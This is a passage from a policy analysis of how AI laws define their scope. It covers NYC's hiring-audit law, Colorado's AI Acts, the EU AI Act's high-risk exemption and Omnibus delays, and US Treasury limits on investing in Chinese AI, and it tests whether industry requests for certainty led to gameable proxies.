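The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. This kind of liability can work without predicting which models are dangerous, because a court can start from the harm that occurred. It gives developers less certainty beforehand, but also less to gain from training a model with slightly fewer operations to stay below a threshold.

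## Laws that define which automated decisions count

Software that ranks job applicants can treat them unfairly while using very little computing power, so a threshold like California's 10²⁶ operations would never cover it. Lawmakers concerned about such software have instead defined which decisions count, usually by how much the software contributes to them. The proxy in these laws is a description of how a company reaches its decisions. The company can often change that description easily, and it knows the facts far better than any regulator does.

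### New York City's hiring law

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021. It forbids employers from screening job candidates or staff seeking promotion with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use is a separate violation.

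The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. In an example from the city's rules, a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, the group it selects most often. The *impact ratio* for Black applicants is

(170 ÷ 390) ÷ (412 ÷ 797) ≈ 0.84.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The four-fifths rule, a convention in federal discrimination law, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

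New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software whose score, classification or recommendation an employer uses "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The Council did not define "substantially assist", so the phrase is a standard. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined it in rules adopted in April 2023. The rules limit the phrase to three ways of using the software's output.

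- It relies on the tool's output and considers nothing else.
- It gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- It uses the output to overrule a conclusion that somebody reached in another way.

An employer that gives a tool's score 40 per cent of the weight, an interview 30 per cent and references 30 per cent needs an audit, because the score is the heaviest criterion. If it raises the interview to 40 per cent and lowers the references to 20, the score no longer outweighs every other criterion and the employer needs no audit. It could also have the tool produce two scores, one for skills and one for "culture fit", each with 30 per cent of the weight, and give the interview 40 per cent. On a literal reading, the employer would again be exempt, although software supplies 60 per cent of the decision. Under the statute's own words, the tool would surely "substantially assist" in all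 three cases.

Hardly anyone can check this test, although it looks precise. Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risks, told New York City in a letter that very few organisations measure how much weight they give to a tool (*Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, 2023).

### Who asked for the narrower definition

The department's first draft, published in September 2022, already contained the three-part test, so most of the narrowing came before the public had commented on any draft. The only difference in the test was that the draft's third part covered employers who used a tool's output to "modify" a conclusion as well as those who used it to overrule one.

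Businesses that responded that October favored the test but asked for more certainty. ADP, a large payroll and personnel company that sells hiring tools, welcomed the "added precision" because it kept supplementary uses of machine learning outside the law. Seyfarth Shaw's *Comments Regarding Proposed Rules to the Use of Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022), a letter from a law firm that advises employers, called the definitions too general. The firm asked the department to specify which computational processes it meant and to delay enforcement until at least 90 days after the final rules.

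In December the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection removed the words "or modify". Its *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022) says the department made the definition "focused" because of issues raised in the comments, but names no commenter. Neither ADP nor Seyfarth Shaw had asked for this change. The deletion affects cases where software modifies a recruiter's conclusion without overruling it, as when a recruiter rates a candidate seven out of ten, notices a low score from the software and drops the rating to five.

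In January 2023 the US Chamber of Commerce went much further, asking the department to delete the second and third parts of the test. The law would then have covered only tools that employers used without considering any other factor, so an employer could have avoided it by briefly considering a single job reference. The Chamber ended its letter by asking for changes that would give business "the necessary certainty".

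Others warned that the definition was already too narrow. Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents workers, predicted that employers would describe every use of a tool as part of a holistic inquiry in which no factor dominates. BABL AI, which audits algorithms and so stood to gain from a wider law, wrote that it was extremely rare for companies to use a tool in any of the three ways. A coalition of civil rights and community groups told Mayor Eric Adams that business interests had been pressing regulators for an extremely narrow definition.

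The final rules gave neither side everything it wanted. The department kept all three parts of the test and did not restore "or modify". It widened the definition of machine learning by dropping a technical condition, and it required auditors to be outsiders with no financial interest in the tool, although ADP and the Chamber had both objected. The department itself had proposed the weight test that caused most of the narrowing, and the written comments account for only a small part of the change. Companies did, however, ask for certainty and narrow scope in the same letters, as the industry-pressure thesis would predict.

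### Keeping a person in charge

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and the software recommends 50 of them. If the recruiter reads only those 50 files, the employer has rejected the other 950 on the software's recommendation alone and needs an audit. If the recruiter also spends ten seconds on each of the 950 and rejects nearly all of them, the employer can argue that the software's score was only one factor, weighted no more than the recruiter's own impression. The extra reading takes about 2.6 hours, and almost the same people get interviews.

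In the bunching model, this is a case where the proxy takes almost no effort to move. It is also hard to tell lawful avoidance from a breach. A recruiter who defers to the score in practice has given it the most weight, whatever the company writes in its hiring policy, so the law still applies. To prove this, an inspector would have to reconstruct how the recruiter made hundreds of ten-second decisions.

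The law took effect in practice on July 5, 2023. About two months later, Fleischer-Black (2023), in *NYC AI Audit Law*, found only five companies that had published results. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) then trained 155 Cornell University students to search systematically for audits and notices as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes per employer on its website and its pages on two job sites. The students checked 391 employers between October 24 and November 9, 2023. The researchers verified the students' findings and asked the employers about anything the search had missed.

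| Employers | Number checked | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. Employers that recruit Cornell graduates may not be typical. The students also did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

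The roughly 95 per cent of employers without a posted audit did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its use falls outside the definition, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have commissioned an audit and kept the result private, which would be a breach. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether an employer is exempt or breaking the law. They could therefore count the employers that complied but could not calculate what share of covered employers did.

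Employers' replies suggest how often companies relied on the definition. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not covered. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. The law therefore changed that company's behavior, though nobody knows whether its human recruiters are fairer than the tools.

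An employer with a bad result has another reason not to publish it. At $1,500 a day, the fine for one violation is at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination suit can cost more. Publishing an impact ratio of 0.6 would give evidence to anyone considering such a suit. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet in a companion study, people who work in the audit industry estimated that many tools on the market, perhaps most, score below 0.8, and several described clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The published ratios are probably better than those of hiring tools in general, so they are poor evidence that hiring tools are fair.

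### The state audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how the city enforced the law up to June 2025. The audit concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The state auditors tested the complaint system by calling the city's public information line. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt, 2026) reports that most of the calls never reached the department, and that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer. The auditors also checked the department's review of 32 companies that had published bias audits. The department had found little wrong, but the state auditors identified 17 potential violations, in areas such as the bias auditor's independence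 and data quality.

All 32 companies were already visible because they had published. DiNapoli's office found that the department had particular trouble identifying breaches by employers that published nothing, according to a statement that the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted. Relying on complaints makes this worse, because rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved.

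Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The state auditors concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it. The department blamed limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to start looking for breaches that nobody had complained about.

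Better enforcement would catch employers that misapply the weight test, but not those that meet it on paper by adding a quick human review. Wright and colleagues recommend basing the law on what the software does, so that it covers any system that produces a score or ranking from job seekers' data, however the employer says it uses the result. This would require some pointless audits of tools that recruiters ignore, but an outsider could tell whether the law applied by looking at the product, and an employer could avoid the law only by giving up the software.

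### Colorado's "substantial factor"

In May 2024 Governor Jared Polis of Colorado signed the first comprehensive state law on AI, which had a broader test than New York City's law. The Colorado AI Act covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made, or were a "substantial factor" in making, consequential decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and insurance. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted the decision and could alter the result. A score with 30 per cent of the weight can easily change who gets an interview, so a Colorado employer could not have avoided the Act by giving the interview 40 per cent.

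Companies that built or used these systems had to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The Act partly clarified this standard by creating a rebuttable presumption that a company had taken reasonable care if it carried out listed steps, such as running a risk-management program and assessing each system's impact.

This did not satisfy the Act's critics. Byte Back (2026), a blog on privacy law, lists their complaints as broad scope, potential burdens on Colorado businesses and uncertainty about compliance. The last complaint was reasonable, because almost any information that a loan officer reads can alter a decision, so a company could not easily rule out that a minor program was high-risk. The presumption, which helped companies that had accepted their duties, did not help a company find out whether it had any.

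Polis signed the Act with reservations and urged legislators to revise it before it took effect. The start date moved from February to June 30, 2026. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general confirmed he would not enforce the Act that summer, after a company challenged it in federal court. On May 14, 2026, Polis signed a replacement, so the original Act never took effect.

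Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing concern about overregulation, including the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's decision to delay parts of its own AI law. That concern led to a bipartisan legislative committee, and the new law follows its recommendations. Industry criticism clearly contributed, but it is hard to separate the effect of complaints about vagueness from that of federal pressure.

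Colorado's replacement law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the law requires transparency and documentation, and gives consumers certain rights, when an automated tool "materially influences" a consequential decision. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026) lists notice, recordkeeping and human review as the law's main concerns. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes, and the compulsory impact assessments.

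The new law does not resolve the complaint about vagueness. "Materially influence" is no more exact than "substantial factor", and Morrison Foerster (2026) describes the new law as still broadly applicable. It does make mistakes about coverage less risky for companies. Under the 2024 Act, a company that misjudged whether it was covered might have operated for months without required assessments and faced a claim that it had been careless. Now it can resolve most doubts by sending a notice and keeping records. This is worse for the people whose applications the software evaluates, because a lender can disclose a biased tool and comply fully with the new law, leaving them to rely on older discrimination statutes.

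New York's legislature had made a similar trade when it amended the RAISE Act. Gaming has little to do with either change, since a company has less reason to avoid a law that requires less of it.

Colorado may still get a more precise definition. The attorney general must adopt rules clarifying the disclosure requirements by the day the law takes effect, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* (2026). If companies ask him to define "materially influence" in terms of weight, he will face the choice that New York City's department faced in 2022.

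### The EU's list and its exemption

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by use, separately from its computing threshold for general-purpose models. A system can be "high-risk" in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as lifts and medical devices. Article 6(2) covers uses listed in an annex, including hiring, exam marking, credit scoring, policing and asylum decisions. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test their data, keep records and make human oversight possible.

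The Commission's original 2021 proposal classified every system on the annex's list as high-risk. This was predictable but too broad, because a program that only sorted job applications by date would have been subject to the same duties as one that graded the applicants. Negotiators therefore added Article 6(3), which exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm because it does one of four limited jobs.

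- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories.
- It improves something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter.
- It looks for departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing a person's assessment.
- It prepares material for an assessment that a person will make.

The provider decides whether its own system qualifies for the exemption. In 2023 more than a hundred civil society groups urged negotiators to drop it because the companies with most to gain would be interpreting it. Supporters replied that nobody benefits when makers of trivial software carry out risk assessments. The item covering preparatory tasks is the most open to abuse. A program that summarises an asylum file only prepares the official's decision, but a summary that omits one threat could determine the outcome.

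Two safeguards make this exemption harder to exploit than New York City's definition. First, a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people by automatically evaluating traits such as their performance or reliability. This covers nearly any tool that scores job candidates, however much attention a recruiter pays to the score. Second, a provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before selling the system and register it in an EU database, so the authorities can see who claims to be exempt and ask why. In New York City, an exempt employer does not have to do anything, so the authorities cannot easily tell it from one that is breaking the law.

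The table shows how each test applies to the employer that weights a tool's score at 30 per cent, an interview at 40 per cent and references at 30 per cent.

| Law | How much the software must contribute | Is this tool covered? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's statute | "Substantially assist or replace" human judgment | Probably |
| New York City's rules | Be the only or heaviest factor, or overrule the others | No |
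| Colorado's 2024 Act | Assist, and be capable of altering the result | Yes |
| Colorado's 2026 law | "Materially influence" the decision | Probably |
| EU AI Act | Any contribution, if it profiles candidates | Yes |

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to abolish the registration of exempt systems as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant to simplify the Act. The EU's data protection authorities objected that providers would be tempted to claim the exemption without good grounds. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeps registration but reduces the information that providers must submit. Its preamble calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

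They also rewrote the definition of a "safety component", which determines whether AI in a product is high-risk. According to the preamble, the old definition was not clear enough for providers to apply and might have covered too much. Under the new one, a component counts if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to health or safety. A component also counts if its failure would endanger people or property, so a provider can't take such a component outside the definition by describing its purpose differently. Software that schedules a lift's stops to save time would normally fall outside the definition, while software that could open the doors between floors would fall inside it, even if the provider marketed it as a convenience.

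### A date in place of readiness

The largest change in the Omnibus was to the start dates of the high-risk duties. Providers of listed systems were due to comply from August 2, 2026, and makers of products containing AI a year later. Many of the duties are legal standards, such as the requirement that a system be appropriately accurate. The EU had planned to make them more certain through technical standards, which are detailed documents that European standards bodies write with help from industry experts. A company that follows an approved technical standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law.

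These documents were late. The European Commission's proposal also reported delays in appointing national authorities and testing bodies, and warned that companies' costs could rise significantly if the duties began without them. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) gives the same reason for the postponement. European chief executives had also asked for a two-year pause.

The Commission first proposed that the duties begin six months after it confirmed that adequate technical standards or other support were available, or twelve months after for AI in products. If it never confirmed this, they would begin on December 2, 2027, or on August 2, 2028, for AI in products. Parliament and the member states removed the confirmation trigger and kept only those two dates. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the result a "fixed timeline". White & Case's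 *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amending regulation took effect on July 27, six days before the old deadline.

Legislators probably preferred fixed dates to a trigger mainly for legal certainty. Under the trigger, a company planning its 2027 budget could not have known whether the duties would begin that summer or that December. However, the regulation gives no reason for this choice. Its preamble gives the missing support as the reason for delay, and mentions legal certainty as a reason for the Commission to have that support ready in time.

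A fixed start date is a proxy for readiness and can come too early or too late. If the technical standards are still missing in December 2027, the duties will begin before companies have the help the delay was meant to provide. The Commission's version had the same weakness because its final dates were identical. The two versions differ if the work finishes early. Had the Commission confirmed readiness on March 1, 2027, its trigger would have started the duties for listed systems on September 1. Under the fixed date, job applicants and borrowers wait three months longer. Replacing the trigger with a fixed date could therefore only postpone protection.

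Besides its predictability, another advantage of the date is that slow drafting of the technical standards cannot postpone it. Under the trigger, slow drafting would have postponed the obligations of the companies whose own experts help write the standards.

Companies can still ask legislators to change the date. The EU postponed its deadline less than a week before it, and Colorado postponed its Act and then repealed it weeks before it was due to take effect. Firms that prepared early spent money on duties that were delayed or never took effect. A fixed date gives certainty only to companies that believe it will hold, and those that expect another postponement have a reason to wait.

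A known date also gives providers a reason to release systems before it. Under the Act's transitional rules, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. According to the Omnibus preamble, this exemption covers a whole type and model, so a provider that has lawfully sold one unit before the date can go on selling others of the same design without meeting the new requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply in any case.

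A provider could thus release a credit-scoring program in November 2027 and keep selling it to private lenders for years, while a competitor that released an identical program in January 2028 would have to meet every requirement. The bunching model predicts a cluster of launches in the last weeks before December 2. The exemption is most valuable for software that rarely changes, since a significant redesign ends it.

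## US limits on investment in Chinese AI

The chip controls and the rule on rented computing restrict a Chinese developer's access to American hardware, but until 2025 an American fund could buy shares in that developer. Besides money, such a fund brings contacts, managerial advice and a reputation that attracts other investors. Since January 2, 2025, investors have had to classify these deals themselves using the Treasury Department's published criteria, and some deals are banned.

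### Investment coming in and going out

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American companies one at a time. It has nine members, and Treasury chairs it, according to Mondaq's *Unsheathing Its Sword*. The president can block a deal that "threatens to impair the national security". The law does not define that phrase, so the test is a standard rather than a fixed rule. A buyer cannot be sure in advance that a deal will be allowed, but it can ask the committee to review it, and the government will not normally reopen a deal the committee has cleared.

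Buyers who don't seek government clearance can be ordered to divest years later. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a Chinese company to divest a California video equipment maker it had bought in 2020. The government sued in February 2026, the first time it had asked a federal court to enforce such an order, according to Faegre Drinker's *The Intel Report* (2026).

Congress first considered applying the same method to outbound investment. Members had raised concerns about investment in China since 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*. The most ambitious bill, the National Critical Capabilities Defense Act, would have created a second committee to review outbound deals individually. Senators Bob Casey and John Cornyn introduced it in 2021, and the House passed a version in early 2022. The US Chamber of Commerce opposed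 it, and Congress left it out of the CHIPS and Science Act that August.

Gibson Dunn's *Much Ado About Outbound* (2024) says that the failure of legislation increased support for executive action. President Biden signed an executive order in August 2023, and Treasury published its first consultation paper the same day. The paper ruled out case-by-case review. Investors would decide whether a deal was banned, had to be reported to Treasury, or was unrestricted.

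Business opposition therefore helped defeat a standard, and a rule took its place, as the industry-pressure thesis predicts. But the Chamber opposed investment screening itself, and the vague test was only part of its complaint. Treasury probably also had its own reasons for preferring a rule, since it was starting a new program and venture capital deals can close within weeks.

The choice also leaves investors responsible for applying the criteria correctly. Unlike a foreign buyer of an American company, an outbound investor can read the criteria in advance, but no agency approves its deal, and it breaks the law if it misapplies them.

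### The tests for AI

The Treasury Department's final rule, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), covers semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. For AI, how an investment is classified depends on what the Chinese company develops.

| Test | Deal is banned | Investor must notify Treasury |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²³ operations |
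| Training compute, using mainly biological sequence data | Above 10²⁴ operations | Above 10²³ operations |
| Military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use | System designed exclusively for it, or developer intends it | System designed to be used for it |
| Cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or robot control | No ban on this ground | Developer intends it |

Meeting one test is enough to require a notice, which is due within 30 days of completing the deal. Treasury therefore learns about the deal afterwards and does not decide whether it may go ahead.

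In June 2024, Treasury proposed alternatives for each threshold. For the ban, it considered 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations and later chose 10²⁵. For notification, it considered 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ and chose 10²³. For biological data, it considered 10²³ and 10²⁴ and chose 10²⁴.

The biological threshold is low because a model trained on DNA or protein sequences can be useful, and perhaps dangerous, at a much smaller scale than a chatbot. ESM3, a protein model that the American company EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so a Chinese equivalent trained with the same amount of computation would be just over the threshold. The word "primarily" in the rule makes this test easier to avoid than the others, since a developer that mixed enough ordinary text into the training data could argue that the 10²⁵ threshold applied instead.

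One commenter asked Treasury to clarify that a developer could not undercount compute by assembling a system from smaller models. Treasury agreed and went further than the EU. A developer that combines several trained models must add up the compute used to train all of them, and one that transfers knowledge from one model to another must count the training of both. The distilled model in the earlier example had a European total of about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. Its American total would include the 5 × 10²⁶ operations used to train the large model, about fifty times the threshold for a ban.

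Counting the compute used to train the stronger model closes one gap but can bring even very small distilled models under the ban, a result the Commission avoided. It is also hard to do when another company owns the stronger model. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. If that counts as a transfer of knowledge, an investor in DeepSeek would need to know how much compute OpenAI had used, which OpenAI does not publish.

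### What investors asked for

Treasury received 60 letters in its 2023 consultation, many from business associations, and more than 40 on the 2024 proposal. It summarised them without naming the writers. Most commenters in 2023 wanted a clearer, more targeted program that fitted with other federal rules.

In 2024, a few commenters asked Treasury for a pure bright-line rule that would drop the end-use tests for notification and keep only the computing thresholds. Treasury refused, reasoning that a system can matter to national security because of its use or its sophistication, and a compute threshold detects only sophistication. It also refused to exempt sectors such as healthcare, education and agriculture, and it kept a broad definition of an AI system. It accepted that a company that fine-tunes someone else's model strictly for its own internal, non-commercial use is generally not developing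 AI, but this exemption does not apply to the sensitive uses in the table.

The longest argument was over how much an investor has to find out. The rule applies only to investors who know the relevant facts. As in the export rules, an investor who is aware that a fact is highly probable counts as knowing it. So does an investor who would have learned it through a "reasonable and diligent inquiry". Treasury judges an inquiry by what the investor asked, which contractual promises it sought, how it used public and non-public information, and whether it ignored warning signs.

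Commenters said that the target company alone would have much of the information, that public material was often not in English, and that venture deals moved too quickly for a full search. They asked for a safe harbor, a list of steps that would protect any investor who took them. One suggested that Treasury consider only information the investor already had.

Treasury declined both requests, saying that deals differ too much for a fixed list and that looking only at information already in hand "could incentivize purposeful blindness". Instead it added a sentence promising to consider the totality of the facts. That helps an investor who tried and failed to get an answer, but it is far from a bright-line rule. Treasury also declined to publish a list of covered Chinese companies, which would have spared investors much of the work.

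Treasury accepted other requests made in the letters. The proposal referred to an investor's "intent" that a new business would work on covered technology. The final rule refers instead to the investor's "plans", which Treasury can check against business plans and presentations. Employees may accept shares as pay. A passive investor in a foreign fund has a safe harbor if the fund makes a binding promise not to use the investor's money for a covered deal, a condition that a clause in the fund agreement could easily meet.

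Companies asked for more certainty on almost every point, and Treasury gave it mainly where it thought the risk was low. The computing thresholds did not come from these requests alone, since Treasury had raised the idea in its first paper. Treasury's refusals count against the industry-pressure thesis, at least for the AI tests. The compute-only proposal, which Treasury rejected, would have been one of the best examples for the thesis if it had been accepted.

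### A model just under the line

Suppose that two Chinese companies each train a general-purpose model with 100 billion parameters. By the European Commission's formula, the first company's 20 trillion tokens take

6 × 100 billion × 20 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

The second company filters its text more carefully and reaches the same benchmark scores with 15 trillion tokens, which take 9 × 10²⁴ operations. At the average pace of improvement that Epoch AI measured, a developer would get the same reduction by training a little over three months later.

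An American fund may not buy shares in the first company. It may buy shares in the second but must notify Treasury, because 9 × 10²⁴ is far above the notification threshold of 10²³.

The end-use tests can still ban the second deal, but only if the company intends its model for military, intelligence or mass surveillance use. If the company sells the model to a provincial police force to search residents' messages, the fund may not invest, however little compute the training took. If it sells a chatbot and a coding assistant to the public, no end-use test applies. Adding a product that searches software for security flaws would not change the fund's obligations, because cybersecurity use requires only a notification, which the fund must already file.

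Intent is a weak test for a general-purpose model because others can use the model in ways its developer never planned. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a chatbot on Meta's Llama model, although Meta's terms forbade military use. A Chinese developer with no military customers could truthfully tell an American fund that it intended no military use, and the military could still adapt its published model.

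The fund also depends on the developer for the training compute figure. A company that reports 9 × 10²⁴ operations can accept American money and one that reports 1.1 × 10²⁵ can't, so both the developer and the fund would prefer the lower figure. The refusal of a safe harbor matters most here, because it means that a fund with good reason to doubt the figure cannot rely on a signed warranty.

Chinese developers probably have little reason to train smaller models just to stay below the threshold. In the bunching model, the penalty for crossing it is losing American investors, and a leading developer can raise money in China instead. A smaller company that needs American backers is more likely to keep its models below the threshold.

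### Filings, a fine and a move to Singapore

Treasury reported in *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) that it had received about 100 notifications covering semiconductors and AI in the program's first 21 months, or fewer than five a month. They came from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks and individuals. Treasury also said it was monitoring investments that might have been banned or that nobody had reported, but did not say how many there were.

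In April 2025 a Chinese fund controlled by the American company Amidi, the parent of the start-up investor Plug and Play, put about $92,478 into Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. Amidi did not notify Treasury, which fined it $200,000, more than twice the size of the investment, in the first penalty under the program, according to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026). Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026) dates the penalty to July 2026, though Treasury announced it only in October. Investors must notify Treasury of investments in developers of robot-control software whatever the training compute, so a program with only computing thresholds might well have missed the deal.

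There is no public count of the deals that American investors abandoned because of the program, and no systematic evidence that funds restructured to avoid it. Some restructuring came too early to be a response to the final rule. In June 2023, two months before the executive order, Sequoia Capital announced that it would separate its Chinese business. It was already under political pressure over its Chinese investments, so the prospect of controls may have contributed to the decision.

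The best-documented attempt to test the program's limits involves Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes an AI agent. The American venture firm Benchmark invested in Manus in spring 2025, and Treasury began to examine the deal. Press reports said Benchmark's lawyers had cleared it partly because Manus built its product on other companies' models. Under the rule, a company that uses someone else's model without substantially modifying it does not count as its developer. Manus later moved its base to Singapore. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) says Treasury struggled to justify its review after the move.

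Manus may have moved for other reasons, such as easier access to American models and customers. But the dispute was about whether Manus developed AI at all and whether it was still Chinese, not about its training compute.

### From thresholds to a flat ban

In December 2025 Congress gave the program a statutory basis by passing the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act) as part of the annual defense law for fiscal 2026. Covington's *FY26 NDAA Outbound Investment Provisions Overview* (2025) calls it a modest expansion that followed several years of debate. The act kept the system of self-classification but addressed some of the complaints from 2024 by providing for confidential, non-binding feedback on planned deals and allowing Treasury to publish a partial database of covered companies.

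HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) notes that the COINS Act changed nothing immediately because Treasury first had to write new regulations. Treasury has until March 13, 2027 to do so. Congress extended the program to supercomputing and hypersonic systems and authorised Treasury to set technical parameters for each sector, according to *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026).

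Treasury's proposal of October 22, 2026 sets no threshold for AI. It would ban investment in any covered company that develops any kind of AI system. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) describes this as much stricter than the current tests, under which many AI deals need only a notice. Rhodium Group attributes the change to a recognition that AI is advancing too fast for a single benchmark to identify the advanced models. The proposed definition of an AI system covers anything that runs on a model, including agent software, industrial robots, autonomous vehicles and drones.

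The proposal would treat the two companies in the example above the same, and neither could gain anything by training with fewer operations. An investor would no longer have to ask a developer how much compute it had used or what it intended. The proposal is clearer than the present rule and harder to game, but it is far more over-inclusive, because it would put an app that identifies diseased tomato plants in the same class as a system for choosing military targets. In 2024 Treasury said that it did not want to capture companies whose AI served only consumer or other harmless civilian purposes.

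Treasury would also lose information, because a banned deal produces no filing unless someone makes it illegally and then reports it. Treasury had justified the notification system partly because the filings would show where American money was going and help it design later rules.

Treasury's proposed rule would still allow some investment in Chinese AI. *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) reports that the proposal applies only to investments above $50,000 and excludes many financial ones, including stock purchases. Two of China's main model developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Treasury is less concerned about people who trade shares on an exchange, since they rarely give a company advice or introductions.

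Without the computing thresholds, more would depend on which companies count as Chinese. The current rule covers a company that has its headquarters, incorporation or principal place of business in China, or is at least 50 per cent owned by Chinese persons. It also covers some companies that depend on a Chinese affiliate for more than half of their revenue, spending or other key financial figures. The Chinese founders of an AI company could move it to Singapore with its staff and spending, hold 45 per cent of the shares and have a contract that lets them appoint the management. The company would then probably fall outside the current rule, although the same people would still run it.

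The proposal would cover that company, because it adds any entity that a Chinese person can direct "through the ownership of voting securities, by contract, or otherwise". It would also look at where a company does its main business, regardless of where it is formally headquartered. Rhodium Group thinks Treasury wants to avoid another case like Manus. An investor can apply the 50 per cent test with only a list of shareholders, but would have to read the founders' contracts and judge who really runs the company to apply the new one. Investors have until December 7 to comment.

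## Is industry pressure the cause? The cases compared

Treasury raised the idea of computing thresholds before investors asked for them, refused to rely on them alone, and now proposes to drop them for AI. This history fits poorly with the industry-pressure thesis, in which companies ask for certainty, lawmakers respond with a proxy, and companies then change the proxy's value while the risk stays about the same. The table shows how far each case followed that sequence.

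| Case | Who asked for certainty, and when | Resulting proxy | How companies responded | Link between proxy and risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls | Companies, after BIS had set the 2022 limits | Chip speed, with transfer rate (2022) or density (2023) | Nvidia redesigned chips to fit under both versions | Weak in 2022; stronger in 2023, except for running finished models |
| Rented computing | No public request before the rule | Total TPP rented to Chinese companies | Only legal advice so far | Untested, but customers could split work between sites |
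| EU computing threshold | Companies, mostly after 10²⁵ became law | Training compute | No documented bunching | Weakening, mainly because training methods improve |
| US frontier bills | Trade associations, before SB 1047 lost its performance clause | Training compute, plus training cost or revenue | Lobbying, but no documented redesign | Weaker after the amendment, but SB 1047 never took effect |
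| Automated decisions | Employers and vendors, after New York City had drafted its test | The software's weight in a decision | Few published audits; one employer stopped using its tools in the city | Unknown, because outsiders cannot see the weights |
| Investment in Chinese AI | Investors, whose main requests Treasury refused | Training compute and intended use | About 100 notifications, one fine and one disputed move to Singapore | Weakening; Treasury proposes a flat ban |

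None of the six cases shows the whole sequence. The best-documented gaming involves chips, but BIS had chosen its 2022 limits before companies wrote to ask for clarity. The clearest example of a request that weakened a bill is the loss of SB 1047's performance clause, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so no developer ever had a reason to train a model just under its threshold.

New York City's hiring law comes closest to having both a request for legal certainty and signs of gaming. But the city's own department had written the weight test before anyone commented, and nobody can tell how many of the employers without a published audit rearranged their hiring to avoid it.

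For rented computing, the EU threshold and the investment rules, gaming is still mostly a prediction from the bunching model. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that companies are not gaming these rules. Few leading developers publish their training compute, and employers do not publish how much weight a recruiter gives to a score. Nvidia publishes its chips' specifications, so anyone could see that the H20 fell just below a limit. Researchers may have found gaming in chips because the data were public.

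Officials or legislators wrote the first version of nearly every proxy in the table. The main exception is the $100 million figure in SB 1047, which Wiener added after the complaints. Otherwise, companies' visible influence came later, when the government decided how to define the proxy, how high to set the threshold and when the duties would begin.

### Three requests in the name of certainty

A company that asks for certainty may want a clearer line, a narrower scope or a later start. These have different effects on how well a law follows risk.

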